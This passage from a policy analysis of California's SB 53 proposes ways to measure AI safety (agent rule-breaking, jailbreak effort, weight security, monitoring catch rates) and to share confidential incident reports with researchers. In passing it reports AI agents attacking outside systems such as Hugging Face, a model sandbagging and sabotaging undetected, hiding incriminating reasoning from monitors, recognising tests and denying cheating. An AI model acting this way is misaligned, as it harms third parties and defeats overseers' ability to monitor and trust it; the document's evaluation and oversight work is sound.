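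OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result from AISI's. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran both models in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its internal work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about 0.6 and 1.3 per 1,000 tasks. Astra looked about twice as safe as Sol in OpenAI's test but more than four times as dangerous in AISI's. Both results could be right, because a model may behave well in routine coding and badly when it is stuck on a hacking problem. But a company that could choose its test after seeing the results would almost always have a favorable result to report.

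A fixed test removes that choice. The agency would set the tasks, instructions, tools, computing budget and scoring before the models exist, then run old and new models under the same conditions. This would make the results comparable, but the models would still differ in capability.

An evaluator can deal with that difference by comparing models of equal capability. Suppose that before the law, a company's best model broke the rules in 8 per cent of runs. Three years later, its best model does so in 12 per cent, but its small, cheap model, which matches the earlier best model on separate capability tests, does so in only 4 per cent. Comparing the best models suggests that safety has worsened. When capability is held equal, the company's safety practice appears to have improved, although something other than the law may have caused the improvement.

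The evaluator should report both comparisons, since the public is exposed to the new model's actual behaviour, not its behaviour adjusted for ability. Matching also fails at the frontier, where no earlier model can do what the newest one does.

### Effort needed to defeat misuse safeguards

Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop a model from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. Testers can measure their strength by how long skilled people take to get around them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of such testing. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.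 Every system still had some weakness, and protection varied between companies.

The hours of effort an attacker needs to get a model to comply with a harmful request are more informative than the percentage of such requests it refuses, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

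A fixed set of prompts can also make comparisons between models misleading. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests used prompts that automated attackers had designed to break its earlier models, so those models naturally did worse, as OpenAI acknowledges. For a fair comparison, testers need to spend the same number of hours attacking each model afresh. Astra also did better than earlier models when OpenAI tested them with attackers that adapt to the model's answers.

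The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak depends on the attackers' tools as well as on the safeguards. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A later fall in the hours needed might only reflect attackers' better tools, so testers should also retest one old model each year as a reference.

A law could affect this measure, since SB 53 already makes large developers describe their safeguards. The measure is fairly directly related to catastrophic misuse, but attackers can switch models. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Better safeguards on closed models may therefore only delay an attack by a few months. Companies could game the measure by blocking the testers'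 known methods or by strengthening safeguards only in the version they submit, so outside testers should test the public version without warning the company.

### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters, monitoring or account bans, and the company can't take the copy back. Weight security therefore matters for almost every kind of misuse.

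RAND researchers have proposed five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. But a list of installed controls doesn't show that they work. OpenAI announced stronger encryption and protection for weights, isolated testing environments and more monitoring in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. An evaluator would want to know whether skilled attackers could still get through. To test this, the company could place a dummy file among its real weights and give an independent team a fixed budget and a fixed amount of time to copy it.

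The same defences will probably protect less each year as attackers get better tools. Both Astra models broke into a network with strong access controls and no planted weakness. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security staff were defending the network, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result is still a good reason to repeat security tests with current tools rather than rely on an old certificate.

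A law can affect this measure because companies control how much money and staff they put into security. A government security agency or a vetted contractor could verify the level reached and publish only that, to avoid helping thieves. A company might offer its best-defended servers for the test while keeping other copies of the model on a cloud partner's machines. The tester should therefore choose which servers to test from a complete list of the places where copies exist.

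### Time to detect and contain an incident

Quick detection can turn a potential disaster into a minor incident. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover how a company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a law can plausibly influence response times.

The measure depends heavily on when timing starts. In AISI's July incident, the agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. Staff discovered it on the 28th after a security alert, and contained it within about an hour of discovery. A company could describe the same response as taking one hour or three days. Timing should start at the first unauthorised action, which investigators can usually establish only from the logs.

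Incidents that nobody discovers have no detection time, so they drop out of the average and make a company with poor monitoring look fast. Staged incidents solve this problem because the testers know which ones were missed. Suppose independent testers stage ten incidents at each of two companies. The first company detects nine, typically after five hours, and the second detects three, typically after one hour. If the testers average the times for only the detected incidents, the second company looks better. If they count each miss as taking longer to detect than the exercise lasted, the second company's median becomes "not detected".

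Outside testers can verify the results as long as few people inside the company know the test dates, since a company that learned them could put extra staff on duty. The link to catastrophe is strong for slow events, such as an agent spreading through a network over several days. It is weak for fast ones, such as a model giving someone dangerous instructions, because the company can't take the instructions back.

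### Share of agent activity monitored

Regulators can easily put this measure on a form, but it means little on its own. OpenAI already monitors all use of Astra in which the model operates tools, both inside the company and among customers, so its score would be 100 per cent and could not improve.

The company also found that Astra had become harder to monitor. The model is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors examine. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Monitoring therefore probably gave less protection per run, even though coverage was complete.

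A better measure multiplies coverage by the share of violations that the monitors catch. If a company monitors half its runs and catches 80 per cent of the violations in them, it catches 40 per cent overall. If it then monitors every run but its monitors catch only 40 per cent of violations, the overall share is still 40 per cent, even though coverage has doubled.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control while leaving the people responsible unable to prevent harm. Asking the models about their own behavior isn't an adequate substitute either, because in AISI's study they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

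A law could raise monitoring coverage quickly, and auditors could check it against server logs. Companies could inflate it by applying a simple filter to everything and counting that as monitoring. Regulators should therefore also require companies to report what share of violations their monitoring catches, measured with violations that outsiders have planted.

### The gap between capability and safeguards at release

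This measure comes closest to what a safety plan is supposed to control. An agency would list the safeguards that each level of dangerous capability requires. At release, an outside assessor would determine the model's level and record which safeguards were missing or had failed a test. For Astra, OpenAI said the safeguards had to cover malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. An assessor could mark each safeguard as in place and tested, in place but untested, or absent. The results should name the missing safeguards, because a single number would give a missing log file the same weight as a missing defence against weapons requests.

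A company can make the gap appear smaller by underestimating its model's capability. AISI has shown that measured capability depends on how much computing power testers let agents use. In the hard network test, Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. A minimum computing budget and an outside assessment would make such underestimation harder, but the assessor would need access to the model before release.

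The law should require an assessment before a company gives a model internet access or wide internal use, as well as at public release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so an assessment at public release would have come too late. Legislators could improve results on this measure by requiring the assessment or, more forcefully, by barring release until the gap closes. Reasonable experts would still disagree about which safeguards to require.

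### Expert forecasts of risk

Forecasts are the only candidate measure that addresses catastrophe itself. Every year, organisers could ask a standing panel to estimate the chance of a catastrophe within five years, and what that chance would be if the legislature repealed the law. The difference would be the panel's estimate of the law's effect.

Nobody could check that estimate, and people find it hard to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.5 per cent risk. The organisers can score the panel on questions that resolve within a year, such as the results of AISI's next test, although skill at these may not carry over to forecasting rare disasters. A law might also change the forecasts merely by reassuring people. Anyone who controlled the panel's membership could influence the answer, so an independent body should choose the members before the questions are known and keep the same people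 where possible.

Forecasts are not independent of the other measures, because the panel will have read those measures. They are most useful for combining evidence about misuse, theft and loss of control, which are not measured in a common unit. The organisers should publish each forecaster's reasons so that readers can see which measures changed the forecasts.

### Models that recognise tests and companies that train for them

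Most of these measures depend on tests, and Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. According to a critical Transformer article on Astra's release, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being evaluated.

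A model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave better than it otherwise would because it expects a grade, or break rules it would otherwise follow because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its result for Astra. But a model's belief that a target is fake doesn't make its behaviour safe. According to Transformer, AISI noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions in the real world.

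Companies can also distort the measures. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Astra showed no cheating on a test that closely reproduced the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, thought this looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI suppressing specific behaviours without addressing their cause. OpenAI later added to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

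Keeping test tasks undisclosed prevents developers from training on them, but the model might still recognise that it is in a test. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent in a sandbox worked out that it was at AISI and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures. Testers can make tasks more realistic by basing them on real work. They can also run each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the model behaves very differently in the two, an evaluator should be wary of both results.

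Companies could fairly object that they can't contest the results of a secret test. The agency could let a second evaluator review disputed results before publication, and it could release the tasks once it retires them.

Rotating the tasks limits how long companies can train for them, and it becomes necessary anyway as models begin to score near the maximum on old tests. OpenAI dropped two of its tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them. Rotation can make results hard to compare from year to year, but if testers replace only a third of the tasks each year, they can use the remaining two-thirds to compare one year with the next.

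Using several indicators makes gaming harder, since a company would have to distort all of them. This protection is weaker if the indicators share a flaw. For example, a model that recognises tests could distort both the count of unauthorised actions and the assessment of its capabilities. The set should therefore include measures that don't depend on how the model behaves under test, such as attempts to steal a dummy weight file.

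Legislators could also avoid attaching fines or rewards to the scores, and penalise only false data and obstruction of the testers. Companies would then have less reason to game the measures, although publishing the scores could still affect their reputations.

A legislature with a limited budget could start with measures of unauthorised actions by AI models, the effort needed to defeat safeguards, the security of model weights and the time taken to detect incidents. The first three cover loss of control, misuse and theft respectively, and the fourth shows how well a company responds when prevention fails. The statute should name these subjects and leave the choice of tests to an agency that can change them.

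| Measure | Could the law move it? | Bearing on catastrophe | Who could verify it | How companies could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per fixed number of test runs | Yes, through training and testing | Direct for loss of control; confounded by capability | Outside testers with access to the model | Train on the test; choose easy tasks |
| Expert effort to defeat misuse safeguards | Yes | Fairly direct for misuse; attackers can switch models | Outside testers using the public version | Block only the testers' known methods |
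| Security of model weights | Yes, through spending and staff | Strong, because theft removes other safeguards | Security agency or vetted contractor | Offer only the best-defended servers |
| Time to detect and contain an incident | Yes | Strong for slow incidents, weak for fast ones | Outsiders who stage incidents | Start the clock late; learn the dates |
| Share of agent activity monitored | Yes, quickly | Weak without the catch rate | Auditors with server logs | Count a cheap filter as monitoring |
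| Gap between capability and safeguards | Yes, especially if it can delay release | Close, but depends on judgement | Outside assessor with early access | Underestimate capability; list untested safeguards |
| Expert forecasts of risk | Yes, sometimes only by reassuring people | Addresses catastrophe itself, but nobody can check it | Independent panel, for short-term questions only | Influence who sits on the panel |

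## Public summaries and researchers' access to confidential reports

Incident reports can help evaluate a safety plan law only if evaluators can read them. SB 53 keeps the reports that companies send to the state confidential and requires a yearly summary instead. That summary will probably contain too little detail to show whether the law works, and independent researchers have no right to see the reports themselves.

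### What happens to a report under SB 53

A report that a developer files through the state's confidential portal is exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request state documents. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but the law sets no deadline. The Office or the Attorney General may pass it to certain other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

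The California Legislature set different rules for each kind of document:

| Document | Who may receive it from the state | What the law provides for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents the Office has reviewed |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | The law names nobody | Nothing |
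| Whistleblower report | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of reports the Attorney General has reviewed |
| Text redacted from a framework or transparency report | Nobody, because the company keeps it (for five years) | The redacted document, with a description of the redaction and the reason for it |

The internal-use summaries are the most closely guarded. The Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and no public summary covers them, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any public release.

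Incident reports could also bypass California. The Office may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to SB 53's, and a developer can then follow that rule instead, even if it doesn't require a report to the state. California's summary could then show fewer incidents even if they hadn't become rarer. A drafter can prevent this by requiring companies to send the Office a copy of any incident report they file with the federal government.

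The whistleblower summary leaves out concerns that employees raise with a manager or a federal authority, and the law doesn't require the Attorney General to review whistleblower reports. Large developers must already run an anonymous internal channel and share its disclosures with their directors every quarter, so they could easily send the state a count at the same time.

Nobody has the job of checking whether redactions were justified, and by 2033 a company could have destroyed the text it removed from a framework in 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further on incidents by requiring signatories to keep all related documentation for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

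No summary has appeared yet, and none is due. The Office must produce summaries "beginning" on 1 January 2027, whereas the Department of Technology must send its report on the law's definitions "on or before" that day. The deadline for the first summary is therefore unclear, and the Office could arguably take until late 2027. The summary goes to the Legislature and the Governor. The law doesn't require the Office to put it online, but the records exemption doesn't mention the summaries, so anyone should be able to request a copy.

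If the state treated the year's other break-ins as it treated the Hugging Face attack, its first summary could list zero incidents, even though agents from several companies attacked outside systems that year.

SB 53 has no clause on researchers' access to the reports. Officials also have a reason not to share them informally. Under California's general rule on public records, an agency that shows an exempt document to one member of the public can lose the right to withhold it from others. A legislature that wants researchers to see the reports should therefore authorise the Office to share them and state that doing so doesn't waive confidentiality.

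### Why anonymity fails with a handful of firms

Removing a company's name from a public summary does little to hide its identity when the law covers few companies and newspapers follow all of them. If a summary mentioned an unnamed developer whose models had entered three organisations' systems, readers could quickly identify Anthropic from news coverage such as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* would likewise let them identify OpenAI from an entry about agents that behaved unexpectedly on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

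Suppose that the law covers five developers and that they report four incidents in a year. All four are invented:

| Incident | Type under SB 53 | What the press had reported |
|---|---|---|
| An agent disrupts a hospital's drug pumps, and two patients are hurt | Loss of control | The hospital named Firm A |
| A model secretly disables its developer's monitoring | Deception | Firm B described it in a blog post |
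| A model fakes its activity logs for a month | Deception | A former employee of Firm C told a newspaper |
| A thief copies a model's weights and uses the model to plan an attack that injures a guard | Theft of weights | Nothing |

If the Office published a one-line description of each incident, readers could identify Firms A, B and C from press coverage. Only the firm involved in the theft would stay anonymous, and a random guess among the five firms would have a one-in-five chance of naming it.

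The Office could publish only the number of incidents of each type. Two standard ways to stop small counts from identifying anyone are to withhold every count below a threshold, such as five, and to add random noise to every count.

| Type of incident | True count | Counts below five withheld | One possible result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | 1 | Withheld | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | Withheld | 1 |
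| Loss of control | 1 | Withheld | 3 |
| Deception | 2 | Withheld | 1 |
| Total | 4 | Withheld | 5 |

Withholding small counts leaves the whole table blank, including the total. In a year with higher counts, the Office might also have to withhold some larger ones, because readers could otherwise work out a missing figure by subtracting the published figures from the total.

The noise in the last column follows a method called differential privacy, which guarantees that the published figures would be nearly as likely whether or not any single incident was in the data. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets how strict the guarantee is. At ε = 1, adding or removing one incident can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Statisticians commonly achieve this by drawing the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical, with a sharp peak at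 zero. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1.

Noise of that size wouldn't matter in a count of 10,000, but it can be as large as a count of one or two. A true count of one would round to zero or less about 30 per cent of the time, and a true zero would round to one or more just as often. In the table above, the noise has added a catastrophe that never happened. Comparisons between two years are even less reliable, because the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 2, twice the size of a real fall from two incidents to one.

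Even this much noise hides only whether a single incident occurred. If one firm could have up to four incidents, hiding whether it had any would take four times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 5.7.

Pooling several years would raise the counts, but at two deception cases a year the Office would need three years to reach five. Adding reports from New York and Illinois wouldn't help much either, because those states cover mostly the same companies, which would often report the same incidents to them.

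The Office can't keep companies anonymous and still publish figures that are much use to an evaluator. A drafter would do better to give up anonymity for basic facts and have the Office publish the developer's name, date, type and severity for each incident. Companies may object that the largest of them would look worst simply because it runs the most agents. Publishing a measure of exposure beside the incident counts, such as the number of agents each company runs, would largely answer this objection.

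Whistleblower reports are different because the people at risk are individuals, and only a few employees may have known about a given problem. The Attorney General should continue to publish only totals for these reports, even if that makes the figures less useful.

### What a summary needs to contain

SB 53 requires the Office to summarise "information about critical safety incidents" but doesn't specify which information. A summary that could support an evaluation would contain at least:

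- the number of reports that the Office received, reviewed, rejected as outside the definition and had not yet reviewed, with separate figures for developers and the public;
- the number of covered developers that reported an incident, confirmed that they had none (a zero return) or filed nothing;
- the exposure denominator for each type of incident, such as agent runs or model-months;
- the date, severity and means of detection of each incident, and whether anyone has checked the fix;
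- the definitions in force, with counts under both the old and the new ones whenever they change;
- corrections to earlier years;
- the number of incidents or details withheld, and the grounds for withholding them.

The count of unreviewed reports matters because SB 53's summaries cover incidents that the Office has reviewed since the last summary, regardless of when they happened. Suppose the Office receives 40 reports in each of two years. It reviews 10 in the first year, then hires more staff and reviews the other 70 in the second. The summaries would show incidents rising from 10 to 70, although companies reported the same number each year.

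A zero return is only as reliable as the company's monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A company that relies only on automated alerts could therefore honestly file a zero return for a year in which incidents occurred. The return should state which kinds of monitoring the company used.

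Definitions are likely to change soon, since Newsom's panel of experts has proposed wider incident reporting. If legislators adopt the proposal, the number of reported incidents will jump in the first year even if nothing else changes. The Office could keep the yearly counts comparable by marking each report that would also have qualified under the 2025 definition. The whistleblower summary would have the same problem, because the experts also want to extend protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

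Keeping definitions constant for too long also causes problems. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" if the categories were based on the technology of a decade ago, while constant revision makes it impossible to compare one year with another. The Office could keep a few broad categories fixed, such as theft, loss of control and misuse, and attach more detailed labels that it can revise every year.

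This is more work than SB 53 requires, but most of it is bookkeeping. The Office already knows how many reports it has received and reviewed, and the companies have the figures for agent runs. Unreviewed reports could contain errors, so the Office should publish only their number, not their contents.

### Tiered access, step by step

Even a good summary can't include everything an evaluator needs to know. Tiered access gives vetted researchers more of the same data than the public, and regulators more than researchers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed an early version for AI. Developers would report safety-critical information to government and to one another, and independent experts in universities and civil society would receive the key parts.

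In a safety plan law, the public would get the summary and the basic facts of each incident. Vetted researchers would get the reports themselves, with any details that could help an attacker removed. Regulators would see everything. California's November proposals would strengthen the regulators' tier by having licensed verifiers give the state unredacted findings, according to UA.News. The researchers' tier could work as follows:

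1. **Vetting.** A research team submits its question, its methods, the data it needs, its funding and any ties to AI companies. An independent panel decides within a fixed time. A company can object to the release of particular details but can't veto the project. The panel turns away anyone who holds shares in a covered company.
2. **A secure environment.** The team works on computers that the state controls, with no internet connection and no means of copying files out. The system logs every search.
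3. **Checks on outputs.** Before a table or a draft leaves the environment, two trained reviewers look for trade secrets and for details that would help an attacker. They can't ask for changes because a conclusion embarrasses a company or the state.
4. **Delayed release.** Findings about a weakness stay confidential until the company has fixed it or a set period, perhaps six months, has passed. An official who wants to extend the delay must give a written reason.
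5. **Penalties for misuse.** A researcher who leaks data loses access and faces a fine, or prosecution if the leak was deliberate. The researcher's university can lose access too, which gives it a reason to supervise the work.

Suppose a team wants to know whether companies fix faults faster when outsiders discover them. For every incident, it needs to know who found the fault, when the company learned of it and when someone confirmed the fix. SB 53 doesn't require the public summary to include any of this. In the secure environment, the team could extract the dates from the full reports and publish the typical delay for faults found by outsiders and for those found by the company, without describing any fault. With perhaps a dozen incidents a year, the team would probably learn as much from reading the case files as from the statistics.

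The state would need to pay for the computers and the reviewers. SB 53 provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have its own expert staff and, if possible, be housed at the University of California. The cluster could host the secure environment, but the CalCompute provisions take effect only once legislators fund them. CalMatters reports that Newsom's experts have suggested paying for the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors.

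### How similar schemes work

The closest legal model for researchers' access is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for these companies' non-public data to study systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections, and to assess whether the companies' precautions work. Evaluators of a safety plan law would ask much the same questions.

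A national regulator, not the platform, vets the researchers. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The regulator then sends the platform a binding request. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. When it asks for a change, it must propose an alternative.

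The route is only about a year old, so no one can yet judge what research it will produce. A related dispute shows that researchers may need a regulator to enforce their access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public. Companies have more to lose from sharing confidential records, so they could well resist harder.

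The United States has used secure environments for much longer. Its federal statistical research data centres, most of them at universities, let approved researchers analyse confidential records that the Census Bureau and other agencies hold on people and businesses. Researchers who use Census data swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality, and breaking it can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Staff check every result before researchers can take it out of the centre.

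These centres show that researchers can study sensitive business records without making them public. However, their staff typically refuse to release a result that rests on only a few firms or that one firm dominates, which would block nearly every result in an industry with five developers. An AI version could copy the oath, the secure computers and the penalties, but its reviewers would have to look for dangerous details rather than details that identify firms. Project approval at the centres can also take many months, and an AI company may have replaced the model being studied by then.

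Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. The number of companies is small, and the agency deals with this by naming them in a public file that has a row for each report. Anyone can analyse the crashes without applying for access.

The disputes have been about the parts that companies may claim are confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Waymo has generally let the agency publish its accounts, while Tesla for years claimed confidentiality for its own. In 2025 Tesla argued in court against releasing such information to *The Washington Post*, saying competitors could use it. Without the written account, a researcher may know that a car hit a cyclist but not whether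 the software or the cyclist made the mistake.

An AI law should therefore give someone other than the company the final say on redactions. The Office could require a specific reason for each redaction, reject blanket claims and let researchers appeal. It could also set an expiry date for redactions, since a software version that is a trade secret this year seldom matters to competitors three years later.

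The crash data also omit the miles each fleet has driven, a flaw that legislators writing AI laws could avoid. Researchers can't calculate crash rates from the data alone, and Waymo's rates are available largely because the company publishes its own mileage. The agency changed some of the reporting criteria in June 2025, so researchers have to adjust for the change when they compare crashes before and after that date.

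### The case for secrecy

SB 53's secrecy has serious arguments behind it, and sharing reports with researchers answers some of them better than others.

Companies say that incident reports can reveal trade secrets. A full account of why an agent misbehaved might describe how the company trained it, which a competitor would like to know. This is a good reason not to publish the full account, but the date, type and severity of an incident rarely reveal anything about training. Having researchers read the rest in a secure environment protects it fairly well. The main remaining risk is that a researcher will read one company's reports and then take a job with its rival. Requiring a waiting period before such a move would help, although it might discourage some of the few people qualified to do the work.

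Security is a stronger objection. A report on how an agent got out of its test environment could show someone how to make another agent do the same. The legislators who passed SB 53 relied on this kind of argument. In their finding on secrecy, they warned that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and they didn't mention trade secrets. Those dangers usually fade once a company has contained the incident and fixed the fault, so they are a better reason to delay publication than to keep a report secret permanently.

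Some faults can't be fixed quickly. A way around a model's safeguards may also work on its successors, or on a model whose weights anyone can download. Regulators should be able to keep such details from researchers indefinitely if they publish how often they do so. Collecting every company's weaknesses in one place also gives spies an attractive target. The Office takes this risk as soon as it stores the reports, but each additional person with access increases it. The state could reduce the risk by storing the technical details of unfixed faults separately and giving researchers only the fields they need for their question.

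The hardest objection to answer is that companies may be less candid if they expect outsiders to read their reports. A company may have lawyers write its report, and the result could satisfy the law while explaining very little. In American aviation, NASA addressed the same fear by removing names from pilots' reports, but that won't protect an AI company that any reader can still recognise.

Keeping reports confidential hasn't guaranteed that companies report candidly so far. OpenAI and Anthropic described their July incidents in public without any known report under SB 53, though Hugging Face had already discovered the attack on its systems. OpenAI allegedly admitted more than 80 losses of control to the Attorney General, which suggests that companies reveal more when someone can compel them to. Ziosi and colleagues likewise say that California will need to ensure that the government receives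 enough information about serious incidents.

Companies probably worry more about lawsuits than about researchers reading their reports. The state can already use the reports against them, so letting a few vetted academics read them too changes little. A legislature could further reduce the worry about lawsuits by barring litigants from obtaining the researchers' notes and copies, as federal law does for the copies of census forms that businesses keep. Litigants could still seek the original records from the company, so victims would keep access to any evidence they could have obtained before.

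Even so, some companies might write less in their reports once researchers could read them. The Office could test this by giving researchers access to older reports first and checking whether new reports became shorter or left more fields blank. If they did, the Office could require more of the information in fixed fields, such as the time of the first unauthorised action and the safeguards that failed, because these fields leave less room for evasive wording than a free-text description.

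## Phased introduction and the search for a comparison group

Even researchers who could read every confidential incident report would need something to compare the reports with. Suppose AI companies ran 60 per cent of their promised safety tests on time in 2025 and 80 per cent in 2027. California's SB 53 might have caused the increase, or the attacks of summer 2026 might have led the companies to run more of the tests on time even without the law.

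A comparison group consists of developers, models or periods not under a duty, and evaluators use it to estimate what would have happened without that duty. If similar companies outside the law went from 60 to 75 per cent over the same two years, the best estimate of the law's effect would be 5 percentage points, not 20:

effect = change among covered companies − change among uncovered companies

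Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. With SB 53, the more basic difficulty is finding any uncovered companies that resemble the covered ones.

### Why the states' different dates don't help

SB 53's duties began for every covered developer on 1 January 2026, and New York's begin a year later. This gap does not give researchers a comparison group, because an AI company trains and tests a model once and sells it in both states. The companies that New York will regulate in 2027 were already following SB 53 in 2026. If the laws set speed limits instead, researchers could use the gap to compare crashes in California with crashes in New York.

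Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws reach effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because they apply wherever users in those states can use the model. A company could in theory escape New York's law by leaving the state, since the law covers only models with a link to New York. Gluck notes that California's SB 53 has no such limit.

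Illinois delays its framework duty until 2028, but a company that has had a framework since 2026 won't change much when a second state requires one. The yearly audit is new, but it starts for all existing large developers on the same day. Companies that qualify later get 90 days from the date they qualify, so they would go unaudited for a while longer, but a young company that has just become large is a poor comparison for OpenAI or Google.

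New York's original approach was very different from California's, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe in *The new frontier*. Evaluators lost little when the two states aligned their laws, because a company facing two different standards would probably have applied the stricter one everywhere.

### The thresholds as a dividing line

A legal threshold can sometimes provide a comparison group. If hundreds of AI companies had revenues between $450 million and $550 million, those just above SB 53's $500 million threshold would closely resemble those just below it. The law would then probably be the cause of any sudden difference in safety practice at the threshold. This method, called regression discontinuity, only works if there are many companies near the threshold and they can't choose which side they fall on.

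Comparing developers just above a law's computing threshold with those just below it requires many developers near the threshold, and they must not be able to choose which side they fall on. Frontier AI meets neither condition. CSIS counted only two developers above the threshold, and the models in the next band down used as little as a tenth of the threshold amount. Companies also decide how much computing to use, so a company could avoid the law by stopping training just short of the threshold.

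The revenue threshold doesn't separate regulated companies from unregulated ones either, because smaller frontier developers still have the law's basic duties. Comparing companies above and below $500 million could therefore measure only what the fuller duties add. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, researchers could follow a company as it crossed the threshold. But a company growing that fast is also hiring staff, winning customers and attracting hackers, which would make the law's effect hard to isolate.

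Even if evaluators found a suitable comparison company below the computing threshold, they would have little data on it, because SB 53 requires nothing from developers that have no frontier model. The threshold will also correspond to more capable models over time. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that pace, four years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, another developer could match it with an eighth of the computing and stay outside the law.

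If legislators raise the threshold in response to the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, the law may stop covering some companies. Evaluators should then track whether those companies keep their safeguards, since that would be one of the few chances to observe similar developers with and without the law's duties.

### Why 2026 is a poor year for a before-and-after comparison

Without a separate comparison group, an evaluator can compare the same companies before and after SB 53 took effect, but much else changed in the law's first year.

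| When in 2026 | What changed | How it could mislead an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| All year | Models became much more capable | Incidents could become more serious even if safety practice improved |
| April | Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability | Caution about one model could look like compliance |
| June | The federal government set up voluntary access to models before release, and barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models | More outside testing and fewer users could both reduce harm |
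| July and August | Companies disclosed break-ins by their agents | Companies had a reason to tighten security whatever the law required |
| August and September | OpenAI paused some of its training | Fewer agent runs would mean fewer incidents |
| September | California passed laws on auditors, and AI executives signed a voluntary White House accord | Companies could be preparing for future audits or keeping a different promise |
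| November | California sued OpenAI | Lawyers could change what companies put in writing |

Several of these changes affected companies that SB 53 covers. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The training pauses that Axios and the Associated Press reported were at the company whose agents had caused the most publicised incident. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leading AI executives endorsed a federal approach in late September that favours self-regulation over government oversight. If safety practices improve in 2027, supporters of the accord will also claim credit for the improvement.

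Monthly data would help a little. If companies began running more tests in January 2026, the summer's attacks couldn't explain the increase. But companies may have started earlier because they expected the law, or even the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A company that had been preparing since then might show no change on 1 January 2026, and an evaluator comparing its testing before and after that date would wrongly conclude that the law had no effect.

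The comparison is more convincing for conduct that companies have no reason to adopt except the law. Neither the attacks nor the accord gave companies a particular reason to send California a quarterly summary of internal risks, so if they now do this, SB 53 is almost certainly the reason.

### Comparisons that a statute could create

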